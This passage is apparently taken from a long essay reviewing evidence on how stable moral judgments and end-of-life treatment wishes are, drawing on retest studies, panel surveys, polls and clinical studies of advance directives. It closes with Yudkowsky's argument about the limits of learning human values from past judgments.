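| Second study | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

Two of the supposedly hard pairs in the first study did not divide participants much, which may explain the higher figures there.

Participants varied widely around these averages. On each hard pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four scored below 60 percent. The score is the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice, so someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

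Even a stability of 86 percent implies a good deal of self-contradiction. Suppose a participant departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time, and each departure is independent of the others. Her answers in two sittings differ when she departs from her usual answer in exactly one of them, which happens about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24). The rate of contradiction across a group is usually lower than its average departure rate suggests. If half the group never departs from its usual answers and the other half does so 28 percent of the time, the average is still 14 percent, but answers differ in only 20 percent of pairs of sittings.

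Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On the most evenly split pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues found more support for the idea that people waver when a choice is close. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients and used the weights to score both patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, answers tended to be less stable when the two scores were closer. This is partly circular, since the wavering answers helped to determine the weights, but it fits the longer response times.

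Someone who sees no reason to prefer one patient over another may choose differently on different days without any change in her values. But close choices reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another, so a learner cannot leave them out.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar wavering on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. They asked 288 people to rate six such acts on a 7-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", and asked again six to eight days later with new names for the characters. About half the ratings changed by at least a point, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between favoring and opposing the act. Only 8 percent of people reversed themselves on Transplant, in which a surgeon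 kills one patient for his organs, compared with 20 percent on a story about diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one.

This 14 percent is the share of people who gave different answers in two sittings, so it is not comparable with the 14 percent in the worked example. If independent slips caused all of these disagreements, each person would depart from their usual answer only about 7.6 percent of the time. But about another 11 percent of the ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, and a two-way choice between patients has no midpoint.

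The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that psychologists often treat as adequate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that how high the correlation needs to be depends on the purpose. A psychologist who used a single dilemma to decide whether people were utilitarians would classify about one in seven of them differently a week later.

### Noise and lasting change

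A slip and a real change of mind both produce two different answers, but researchers can tell them apart by varying the time between sittings. If slips are the only cause, a person is as likely to contradict herself after a week as after ten years. If some people also change their usual answer for good, disagreement grows with the interval because more of them have had time to change. The table assumes everyone slips 14 percent of the time. In the last column, 2 percent of people also switch their usual answer each year and never switch back.

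| Time between sittings | Disagreement from slips alone | With lasting change as well |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 24% | 24% |
| Two years | 24% | 26% |
| Four years | 24% | 28% |
| Ten years | 24% | 34% |

The difference is small at first, so the test needs a lot of people or a long wait. It can also mislead over short periods. A low mood that lasts a few days affects answers given close together in the same way, so disagreement between a person's earlier and later answers rises over the first week or two and then levels off. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes their views look more stable than they are. Disagreement that keeps growing over several years is better evidence that people have changed their minds.

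A third round of questions tests more directly whether changes last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants again after another week. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than the others to change it again, so most of the changes had not lasted. Participants also said whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and whether this had changed their minds. About 16 percent reported a change of mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changed ratings. People are often wrong about why they changed an answer, and a few of the other participants could have really changed their minds. Still, reasons do not seem to cause most of the changes in an ordinary week.

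These results complicate reflective equilibrium, because a principle adjusted to fit a person's verdict on a case will no longer fit if that verdict later changes for no reason. Rawls wanted to exclude verdicts that people give with hesitation, and a retest would be a practical way to find some of them. But excluding the verdicts that change would also remove many of the borderline cases.

### Panels that last for years

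In panel surveys, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly over several years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. They interviewed each group three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how people answer a repeated question. In the first, each person has a settled disposition, and her answers vary around it without changing it. In the second, called active updating, she starts from her last answer and keeps any change she makes.

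The accounts disagree about the best way to predict her third answer. If she updates, the best guess is her second answer, and her first adds nothing. If her disposition is settled, both earlier answers are equally informative, and the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey let the data choose between these with the formula

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

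Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third overall, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. φ should be 0.5 if dispositions are settled and move towards 1 if people are updating.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would repeat the new answer at the third interview, because the first answer is as likely as the second to be the odd one out. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, who make up less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This probably undercounts lasting change, because some of the people who changed for good would also be among the 129. If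 37 people changed for good and the other 220 were wavering, all 37 and half of the 220 would repeat the new answer, which gives the observed 147. Lasting change would then still be only about 1.6 percent of the sample.

That question showed more updating than most. Of the 183 questions and scales that Kiley and Vaisey tested, about 40 percent showed no sign of updating, and for the majority φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they tested the same questions again with a different statistical model, separately for each group of respondents. Settled dispositions fit better in 71 percent of 536 tests and updating in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favored updating in every group, and one of them was whether there was a gun in the home. This is reassuring about the method, because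 a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it.

Opinions on gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while prominent politicians were also changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, but mainly in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president. Those respondents were judging a different administration the second time, so a lasting change in their answers does not mean their values had changed.

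People aged 30 and under showed some lasting change in their answers on whether doctors should let terminal patients die, but there was no evidence of lasting change among older people. On a few other subjects, such as whether aging parents should live with their children, older people updated their views more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not need to think about some questions until later in life. If so, the older people who updated may have been working out an answer to a case they had never had to consider.

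Someone who has no view and answers at random also has a settled disposition, because her baseline never moves, and only a low β distinguishes her from someone with a firm opinion. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, which includes the General Social Survey study, uses 544 questions from ten panels to examine whether people report durable opinions or construct answers from whatever considerations come to mind.

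Four years is also a short part of a life. If 1.6 percent of people make a lasting change on a question every two years, more than a quarter will do so within 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from much longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Most respondents won't go through any given transition in four years. So lasting change can be rare in a short panel and still matter for someone who wrote down her wishes at 35 and needs doctors to act on them at 80.

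### Why broad values look steadier than verdicts

Questionnaires about values usually ask about broader matters than kidney and trolley cases. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used set of values that covers general goals such as security, achievement and the welfare of people close to us. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another on these values.

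Results are more mixed for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, another broad measure, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two teams that gave it to the same people twice. One found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, and the other between 0.46 and 0.75. Kevin Smith, John Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, found that individuals' scores varied substantially over a longer period. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about dilemmas with answers to the items on this questionnaire and on another about cooperation, and found all three about equally stable.

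Some of the apparent steadiness of broad values therefore comes from how researchers measure them. A value score usually combines several answers, so independent slips partly cancel out. If the participant who slips 14 percent of the time answers five yes-or-no questions that all reflect the same value, the majority of her answers will go against her usual view only about 2 percent of the time. Her majority answer will therefore differ between two sittings about 4 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a single question. When Kiley and Vaisey combined several abortion questions into one scale, the scale was more consistent than the separate questions but showed no more or less updating.

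Correlations can also hide change. A correlation measures whether the people who scored highest the first time also score highest the second time. If everyone came to care a little less about authority, the correlation could still be perfect. A correlation also doesn't show how many people switched from approval to disapproval, which is what matters to someone who has to act on the answer.

The stability of people's answers also depends on the content of the questions. On a questionnaire, a person can rate both life and letting people decide for themselves as very important, week after week, without choosing between them. A question about a patient's feeding tube may force her to choose. If the two values count almost equally for her, a shift too small to alter either rating can reverse her verdict. The same shift would not affect her verdict on a healthy patient who wants to live, because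 the two values don't conflict in that case.

Whether people keep their answers therefore seems to depend mainly on how clear the choice is, rather than on whether they are asked about a value or a verdict. People almost never changed their verdicts on the easy kidney pairs, and few reversed their answers on Transplant. A system that learns someone's broad values from such clear cases could predict her answers to other clear cases very well but do little better than guessing on the hard ones.

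A person whose verdict wavers may have changed how she weighs her values, or she may have made a random slip. Boerstler and colleagues tried to test for such a change by fitting a model to each session's choices, a method that Keswani and colleagues later used with more people. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. When Boerstler and colleagues invented a participant who followed fixed rules perfectly, models of her sessions still agreed only 89 percent of the time. They took the gap between 80 and 89 as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the invented participant never slipped, so random slips by real participants could explain some or all of the gap. A fairer comparison would be with someone who applies fixed rules but slips as often as real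 participants do.

### Decades of opinion on letting patients die

Some of the longest records of moral opinion come from polls that put the same question to new people each time. Pew Research Center's *Views on End-of-Life Medical Treatments* (2013) reports on a telephone survey of 1,994 American adults, who said whether doctors and nurses should sometimes let a patient die or always do everything possible to save the patient's life. Its results, together with figures from Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Statistics on American Views of End-of-Life Care*, form a series covering 23 years.

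| | 1990 | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes let a patient die | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| Always do everything possible | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| No opinion | 12% | 8% | 3% |

The share who wanted doctors to do everything doubled, rising 16 points, but support for sometimes letting a patient die fell by only 7. The other 9 points match the fall in the share without an opinion. In 1990, that category also included people who volunteered that it depends, so some of the change could be in how readily people picked one of the two answers. Pew Research Center asked the question in November 2005, about eight months after Terri Schiavo's death, and described attitudes as unchanged since 1990 despite the controversy.

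On other questions, opinion moved towards giving people more control over their own deaths. The share who thought that a person in great pain with no hope of improvement has a moral right to suicide rose from 55 percent in 1990 to 62 percent in 2013. The two trends can be compatible, since someone might think that doctors should never give up on a patient and also that the patient may choose to die. Different people may also account for the change on each question.

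Gallup has asked since 1947 whether the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family request it. A little over a third of Americans said yes that year, and about seven in ten did by 2024. The wording makes a large difference. When Gallup asked in 2013 about helping a patient "commit suicide," only about half were in favor. Pew also used the word "suicide" that year and found 47 percent in favor of laws allowing doctors to prescribe lethal drugs and 49 percent against.

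The whole change in Gallup's record between 1947 and 2024 could have come from new generations replacing old ones, without any adult revising a view. Someone who was 21 in 1947 would have been 98 in 2024, so hardly anyone could have answered both times. Pew's series also took in new adults, since everyone under 41 in 2013 had been too young for the 1990 survey.

Even if the same people had answered both times, the totals would show very little about how individuals' answers changed. Support for sometimes letting a patient die fell from 73 to 66 percent. That fall could have come from as few as 7 percent of people changing their answer, all of them away from support, or from as many as 61 percent, with 34 percent moving away from support and 27 percent moving towards it.

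The mix of people also changes between surveys. In 2013, 59 percent of Hispanic Americans wanted doctors to do everything possible, nearly twice the national figure, so the total would rise as they became a larger share of the population even if nobody changed their mind. This doesn't explain the whole trend, because the share also rose among white Americans and among black Americans, from 34 percent to 52 percent in the latter group, according to Pew Research Center. In the Los Angeles Times article *More think doctors should try to extend lives, no matter how painful*, one bioethicist suggested that families had become excited about new medical technology, and that patients trusted doctors less because they spent less time with them. People's beliefs about medicine could change in either of these ways without any change in how they value life.

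American opinion became more favorable to both gay marriage and legal marijuana over roughly the same years, and surveys that drew a new sample each time would have shown two similar trends. In Kiley and Vaisey's panels, which followed the same people, many individuals made lasting changes in their views on gay marriage. There was little sign of this on marijuana, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that the trend there came mainly from generational replacement.

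Differences between groups in a single survey don't show whether people changed their minds. Pew's 2013 survey asked people to imagine being in great pain from an incurable disease. Among adults under 30, 42 percent would want treatment stopped so that they could die, compared with at least six in ten of those aged 50 and over. The younger adults may come to agree with their elders as they age, or their generation may go on wanting more treatment. People who had thought a great deal about their wishes were also more likely to want to stop (64 percent to 47 percent). Thinking may have led them to that view, but people already inclined to refuse treatment may also have more reason to think about it.

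Nearly a quarter of the adults in that survey said that, within the past five years, someone close to them had been terminally ill or in a coma and the question of withholding life-sustaining treatment had come up. If such experiences regularly reversed people's general view on letting terminal patients die, Kiley and Vaisey should have found lasting change among people over 30, and they did not. But surveys of this kind are poor at detecting specification. Someone could leave a relative's bedside with a much more exact view, for example that she would withdraw a ventilator but never a feeding tube, and still give the same answer to the broad question.

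A citizens' assembly offers a better chance of seeing individuals change. The organizers recruit a cross-section of the public to hear evidence and discuss it over several weekends, as French citizens did in an assembly on the end of life in 2022 and 2023. The organizers can poll each member before and after. Suppose 60 of 100 members support legal assisted dying at the start and 70 at the end. As few as 10 members or as many as 70 could have changed their answers, so the organizers need to link each member's two answers to find out how many did.

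The organizers would also need a comparison group that answers twice without attending the assembly. If people waver on assisted dying as much as they do on the hard kidney pairs, about a fifth to a quarter of the members would change their answers even if the assembly had no effect on them. Another poll a year later would show whether any changes beyond that lasted. Members also learn a lot about medicine and law, so the organizers should ask what each member believes about palliative care and about places where assisted dying is already legal.

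## Clinical studies of patients' wishes about life support

Healthy people who fill in advance directives state wishes about conditions they have never experienced. Some later become seriously ill, and researchers can then ask whether their wishes have changed. Doctors need to know how stable these wishes are because, by one estimate, about a third of Americans need a decision about life support before they die but can no longer make it themselves.

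Researchers can't ask someone in a persistent vegetative state whether she still holds the wishes she wrote down. They can question only people who have come closer to such a condition and can still answer, and they lose from their studies those who die early or become too ill for an interview.

### How often wishes change

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Only 24 gave enough detail to calculate what percentage of wishes stayed the same. In 17 of those, more than 70 percent did.

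Some studies counted people and others counted wishes, so the 70 percent figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of people kept all their wishes. If someone has ten wishes and each independently has a 90 percent chance of staying the same until the next interview, she has only about a 35 percent chance of keeping all ten. Kohut and colleagues described this pattern in the subtitle of a 1997 study: "although most preferences do not change, most people change some of their preferences". Because the studies defined stability differently and waited for different lengths of time, Auriemma and colleagues did not combine them into a single estimate.

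Older adults without a serious illness changed their wishes the most, while hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were steadier. We would expect the opposite if illness changes wishes by teaching people something or altering what they care about. Perhaps the sick had already changed their wishes before the first interview, while healthy people were guessing what they would want if they were ill. Nine of the studies examined whether wishes changed when a person's health did, and their results conflicted.

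Wishes were also more stable among people with more education and people who had already planned their care, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. A national survey of older Americans, summarized in Physician's Weekly, fits the last finding. Of those who said in 2012 that they would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were dying and severely disabled, 92 percent said so again in 2018. For severe pain, the figure was 86 percent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, though. If 85 percent of a group refuses treatment at every interview, a person who refuses once has an 85 percent chance of refusing again even if her two answers are unrelated.

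*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or a preference. Murali and colleagues take this to challenge the earlier finding of stability, but they used a different measure. They counted a patient as unstable if she changed at least once during a study, however many times researchers interviewed her, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several.

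Under that rule, more patients count as "unstable" through ordinary slips alone as the number of interviews grows. The table shows the effect for a patient whose slips are independent and who departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time, the rate Boerstler and colleagues found on some of their hard kidney choices.

| Number of interviews | Chance that her answers differ at least once |
|---|---|
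| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 7 | 65% |

Each extra interview adds, on average, about 8 percentage points to the share of patients who change their answers. In the better studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, each extra interview went with an increase of about 7 points. The match is partly luck, because they had only 15 studies and the 14 percent comes from a different kind of question. Still, more than half the patients in a study can change their answers without any of them having changed what they value.

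In one of the Dutch studies in the review, 206 patients with advanced organ failure answered questions about their wishes four times in a year. About two thirds changed their wishes at least once, which is more than the 45 percent in the table. The share willing to accept life-sustaining treatment stayed the same all year, so the changes in one direction must have roughly cancelled those in the other. These patients may have been less sure of their views than people choosing between strangers with kidney disease, or their illness may have changed some of their wishes.

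How a reviewer describes a figure also affects how stable patients' wishes seem. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that a 2022 study by Campos and colleagues found considerable shifts, which it attributes to symptoms, emotions and family influence. Murali and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as finding that less than a quarter of patients changed their goals.

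The larger difficulty for anyone interested in terminal values is that researchers have rarely asked about people's general goals. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 40 relevant studies. More than half of the preferences they measured were about particular treatments, such as resuscitation, and only four measurements concerned a person's general goals. Hardly anyone wants a ventilator for its own sake, so people may change their answer about one without changing their terminal values.

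### Before and after a hospital stay

Peter Ditto and colleagues designed a study to detect changes in people's wishes as they happened. They interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart. When someone spent more than 48 hours in hospital, the researchers tried to add an interview soon afterwards. They completed these extra interviews with 88 people, on average two weeks after discharge. At each interview, people said whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of four serious illnesses.

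Two weeks after leaving hospital, people wanted less treatment than before they went in. By the next annual interview, several months later, they wanted nearly as much as they had at first. The drop was larger for resuscitation and tube feeding than for less invasive treatments.

The most likely explanation for the dip is that people who were still sore, tired or low temporarily gave more weight to the burdens of treatment. A new terminal value would probably not have disappeared within months, and a new belief about hospital treatment should also have lasted, unless it depended on a vivid memory that faded. Whether to call the change a brief reweighting or noise is partly a matter of taste. But a person whose wishes followed this pattern and who signed a directive during the dip would be refusing treatment they had wanted before and would want again. These are group averages, so a few of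 the 88 may have changed their minds permanently.

### As illness advances

Doctors have made conflicting assumptions about how patients' wishes change as a serious illness progresses. To test these assumptions, Fried, Van Ness and colleagues (2007), in *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness*, followed 226 people aged 60 or over living at home with cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In a second paper on such patients, summarized in NEJM Clinician, Fried's team interviewed 189 people at least every four months. They asked each person whether they would undergo very burdensome treatment to avoid death, and whether they would risk a physical or a mental disability to avoid it.

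On each of the two questions about disability, nearly half the patients gave inconsistent answers over time. Fewer were inconsistent about burdensome treatment. Patients whose health fluctuated were more likely to be inconsistent, but inconsistency was also common among those whose health held steady. Fried's team concluded that the answers reflected passing influences rather than stable core values.

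The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because the slips in the table above would be enough to make more than half the patients contradict themselves over two years of interviews held every four months. The second half is less certain, because people's values can stay the same even when they waver over a close choice, as they did on the hard kidney pairs.

*Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a research summary on a US government website, describes a study by Lisa Lockhart, Ditto and others that comes closer to asking about values. Older people judged whether various conditions would be worse than death. The summary reports that between a quarter and a third of those who had first called coma worse than death later called it better than death, and the same was true of constant uncontrolled pain and of being unable to reason or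 to communicate. More judgments changed when the interviews were further apart, which would be expected if people's views had changed lastingly, but not if they were only making errors at a fixed rate. But anyone who starts at "worse than death" can move in only one direction, so careless answers alone would produce some of the apparent softening.

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people directly about their aims three times over 24 weeks. Between 32 and 43 percent rated extending life as important, depending on the interview, and 61 percent gave it a stable rating throughout. At least 80 percent gave stable ratings to each of five other aims, including comfort and independence. Most of this difference could come from how divided the group was about extending life, rather than from individuals being less settled about it. If every patient had chosen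 randomly between "important" and "not important" at the group's rates for each aim, 29 percent would have rated extending life the same way all three times, and 65 percent would have done so for comfort. The actual figures were well above both, so people did have views on each.

The best evidence that patients' wishes change because their beliefs change comes from studies of how well they understand their own illness. Murali and colleagues describe three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes, and in one of them these patients tended to move towards aggressive treatment. This is what we would expect from the expected-utility example about Joan. A woman who thinks her cancer is curable has a good reason to accept a ventilator for a week, even if her values have not changed. Wishes could also affect beliefs, since a patient who badly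 wants to live may resist believing the prognosis. Mood also plays some part. In another study, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from length of life towards quality of life.

### Living in a condition that looked unbearable

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but cannot speak or move, though most can move their eyes up and down. Jacob Gipson and colleagues asked healthy people to imagine being in this condition. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, 35.8 percent would want doctors to withdraw treatment and 38.9 percent were unsure.

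Among 65 people living with locked-in syndrome, however, 72 percent indicated that they were happy and 7 percent wished for euthanasia, according to a survey described in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the research in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and found that relatives and carers tend to assume these patients' lives are worse than the patients themselves report.

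Happy patients did not always want to be kept alive. In the survey of 65 patients, 58 percent said they would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* surveyed 67 patients in 2007 and found nearly the reverse, with 67 percent envisaging resuscitation if they needed it. The two surveys may have drawn different patients or put the question differently. When researchers returned to the second group in 2013, 39 patients reported on their quality of life, and nearly three quarters said it had stayed the same or improved. These answers leave out patients who had died in the meantime and those who had refused treatment at the start.

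None of these surveys followed the same people over time. They compare healthy people's predictions with the reports of patients who survived and chose to answer, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. But the gap between the two groups is probably too wide for selection alone to explain.

One explanation is that healthy people predict badly. They imagine the first week of paralysis rather than the fifth year, and they overlook what would remain, such as conversation through a letter board. Murali and colleagues also mention projection bias, the tendency to assume that present preferences will persist when health, mood and understanding change. A person who learns that she predicted badly gains a new belief about the facts, but her values can stay the same.

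The other explanation is that illness changes the values. Researchers call this "response shift", and *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking* distinguishes three forms of it. Recalibration is a change in measurement: a patient uses the scale differently, so that "happy" now means happy for someone in her position. Reprioritization is reweighting, as when she comes to care more about her family and less about her work. In reconceptualization, she changes her idea of what a good life is, which could be specification or replacement, depending on how much of the old idea survives.

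Researchers can separate a bad prediction from a difference in values fairly simply, by telling healthy people what the patients report and asking again. Suppose two healthy women say they would refuse treatment for locked-in syndrome. After hearing about the patient surveys, the first says she had no idea and would want to be kept alive, so her refusal came from a mistake about the condition. The second believes the surveys and expects that she too would be content, but she still refuses because she doesn't want to become someone who is content with that. Her refusal never depended on a prediction about her happiness. If she later falls ill, adapts and asks for treatment, her values have changed. Whether doctors should then follow her earlier or later wish is a separate question.

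Patients with less severe illnesses show a similar pattern. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older people with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or dialysis in their present state, but fewer would in imagined states of dependency or terminal illness. The patients may simply have been responding to how bad each condition was, since the imagined states were usually worse than their real one. But many of them were probably already in a state that a healthy 50-year-old would call unacceptable.

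Adaptation matters little in the case of Terri Schiavo, because a patient without any awareness cannot get used to her condition, find it better than she feared or come to value different things. Her earlier wish can't rest on a mistake about how the condition feels, because she feels nothing. But if a patient who seems unresponsive is actually aware, her situation may be closer to that of someone with locked-in syndrome.

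### Misremembering an earlier wish

A study from the same group of 401 older people suggests that many people do not notice when their wishes change, and so would not know to update their directives. Stefanie Sharman, Ditto, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and others asked participants which treatments they would want if they were seriously ill, and a year later asked them to recall their answers. About a third had changed their minds, and most of those people thought their wishes were the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*.

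Someone who had argued herself out of a conviction about the value of life would probably remember doing so. If her answer changed without her noticing, she more likely had no firm view, worked out an answer each time, and assumed the latest one was what she had always said. This isn't certain, because people who adopt a new conviction sometimes persuade themselves that they always held it.

Mood can change people's decisions without their noticing. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2011) put people into a good or a bad mood and asked whether they would want treatments such as tube feeding during a coma. Four weeks later, she put them into the same mood or the opposite one and asked again. A bad mood at the second session made people more likely to change their decisions and was associated with false memories of what they had first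 decided. Because Sharman assigned the moods, the effect is noise in the strict sense, since it required no change in the treatments or the participants' values.

These findings also weaken other studies. Robinson and colleagues point out that false memories may have distorted the answers in five of the studies they reviewed, because those studies asked people to look back and explain how their wishes had developed. The same doubt applies when a patient sincerely tells her doctor that she has always felt this way.

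### Wishes that depend on the form

Many wishes may not be definite until a person has to write them down. Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with real advance directives. They randomly gave seriously ill patients one of three forms. The standard form had no choices selected, the second had comfort-oriented care preselected, and the third had life-prolonging care preselected. Patients could cross out a preselected choice and choose something else.

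Patients were much less likely to ask for a ventilator or other life support when the option to forgo it was already selected on the form. The researchers concluded that many patients construct these preferences on the spot, according to Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (2013). Halpern's team later repeated the trial with 492 patients who had a wider range of serious illnesses. The preselected options again influenced patients' choices, and, as the researchers had expected, they did not reduce the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital.

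The trials assigned the forms at random, so the groups should have had much the same values and beliefs beforehand. A ticked box is very unlikely to have changed what anyone values for its own sake. The trials show that, for some patients, the values they already had were not enough to determine their answer.

A hypothetical example shows how many patients a preselected option might sway. Suppose 70 of 100 patients choose comfort care on a form that preselects it, and 40 of another 100 choose it on a form that preselects the opposite. Then at least 30 in every 100 would have answered differently on the other form. The other 70 may have had a settled wish that neither form would change. So preselecting an option can have a strong effect even if most people know what they want.

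The researchers checked whether inattention explained the result by telling patients afterwards how the forms had worked and letting them choose again. The preselected options still influenced their choices, so it is unlikely that patients had merely overlooked the box. They could have taken the preselected option as a doctor's recommendation, which would give them a new belief about what is usual or wise. They might also have been close to indifferent between the options, or reluctant to contradict a form they had just signed. Halpern's patients probably included both of the groups that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish, people with no view and people who form one on the spot, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from a signed form.

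### People who have made a directive

Defenders of advance directives can accept most of this and reply that the people who matter are those who have made a directive, and that they seldom change their minds. The largest study in their favor, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), followed 4,463 members of a Dutch right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Dutch Christian patients' association for six years. All had a directive. Every 18 months, those who had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family said whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Each time, about 97 or 98 percent said their views were the same or stronger.

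Other studies had similar but less striking results. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86 percent of 85 older people in Granada kept their preferences for 18 months. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) examined 5,646 older Americans who had reported more than once whether their living wills limited treatment. About 12 percent had changed this at some point in eight years. NEJM Clinician describes a survey of 818 physicians, who know what they would be refusing. It asked them in 1999 and again three years later what they would want if irreversible brain damage left them unable to recognize anyone. Van Wijmen and colleagues list this survey among the studies in which people with an advance directive had more stable preferences than people without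 one.

The Dutch result has a serious weakness, which van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge. They asked people whether their views had changed instead of comparing answers given at different times. In the study of false memory, most people whose wishes had changed would have reported no change on such a questionnaire. The true share of Dutch members whose views stayed the same is probably below 97 percent, but their answers don't show how far below.

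There is also direct evidence against the reply. I.M. Matters (2012) reports that in Fried's research, having an advance directive made no difference to whether patients kept their first preferences. In three randomized trials reviewed by Murali and colleagues, helping patients plan their care made their wishes neither more nor less stable. Auriemma and colleagues did find stable wishes among people who had planned, but together these findings suggest that filling in a directive does little to settle a person's mind, and that people whose minds are already settled are more likely to fill one in.

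This group's wishes still deserve a good deal of trust. Only 7 percent of Dutch people had a directive, and these respondents had also joined an association devoted to a particular view of dying. The two associations hold nearly opposite views, yet members of both reported the same stability through illness and bereavement. If anyone has lasting terminal values about life and death, we would expect these people to.

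In each 18-month period, between 6 and 10 percent of the members of the right-to-die association who had been through a life event changed their directive or wrote a new one, although fewer than 2 percent said their views had changed. Van Wijmen and colleagues suggest that these people were making their earlier instructions more precise, which would be specification. For example, a woman who had written "no life support" might add, after watching her brother die, that she would accept a ventilator for a few days after surgery. The association published new versions of its forms during those years, so some members may only have been copying their old wishes onto a new form.

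The final weeks are the hardest to study, and the two results that van Wijmen and colleagues cite from that period seem to conflict. Bischoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of patients changed their instructions about resuscitation near the end of life. Bolt and colleagues found that declining health generally did not change what people with a euthanasia directive wanted. These findings can both be true even if no one's values changed, because an instruction about resuscitation depends on whether the patient could still benefit from it. For example, a man who wants to live as long as he can recognize his grandchildren will ask for resuscitation while he could still recognize them afterward, and refuse it once his doctors tell him he no longer would.

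## The argument that old judgments cannot settle new cases

Some patients chose a different treatment because a box on the form was already ticked, which suggests they had no settled view until someone asked. In two blog posts in August 2008, both using Terri Schiavo as an example, Yudkowsky argued that such gaps limit what a machine can learn about human values from past judgments. His argument combines a hard-to-dispute point about learning from examples with a much less certain claim about people.

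### Boundaries that depend on what people value

The earlier post discusses what makes a poison fatal. Few people would call a substance fatal if it destroyed one kidney, because a person can live with the other. Many would call it fatal if it destroyed most of the brain, even if enough remained to keep the body breathing while a hospital fed it. Both substances destroy an organ, and a doctor could predict the effects of either without deciding whether to call it fatal. People classify the two differently because they care far more about the brain than about a kidney.

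Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends closely on what someone values. "Paperclip" is a natural category for most people, who can test a doubtful object by trying to hold papers together with it. "Death", "person" and "happiness" are unnatural. If electrodes permanently stimulated the pleasure center of a man's brain, people would disagree about whether he was truly happy, largely because they disagree about whether that kind of pleasure is worth having. Yudkowsky thinks most terminal values eventually turn out to be unnatural categories.

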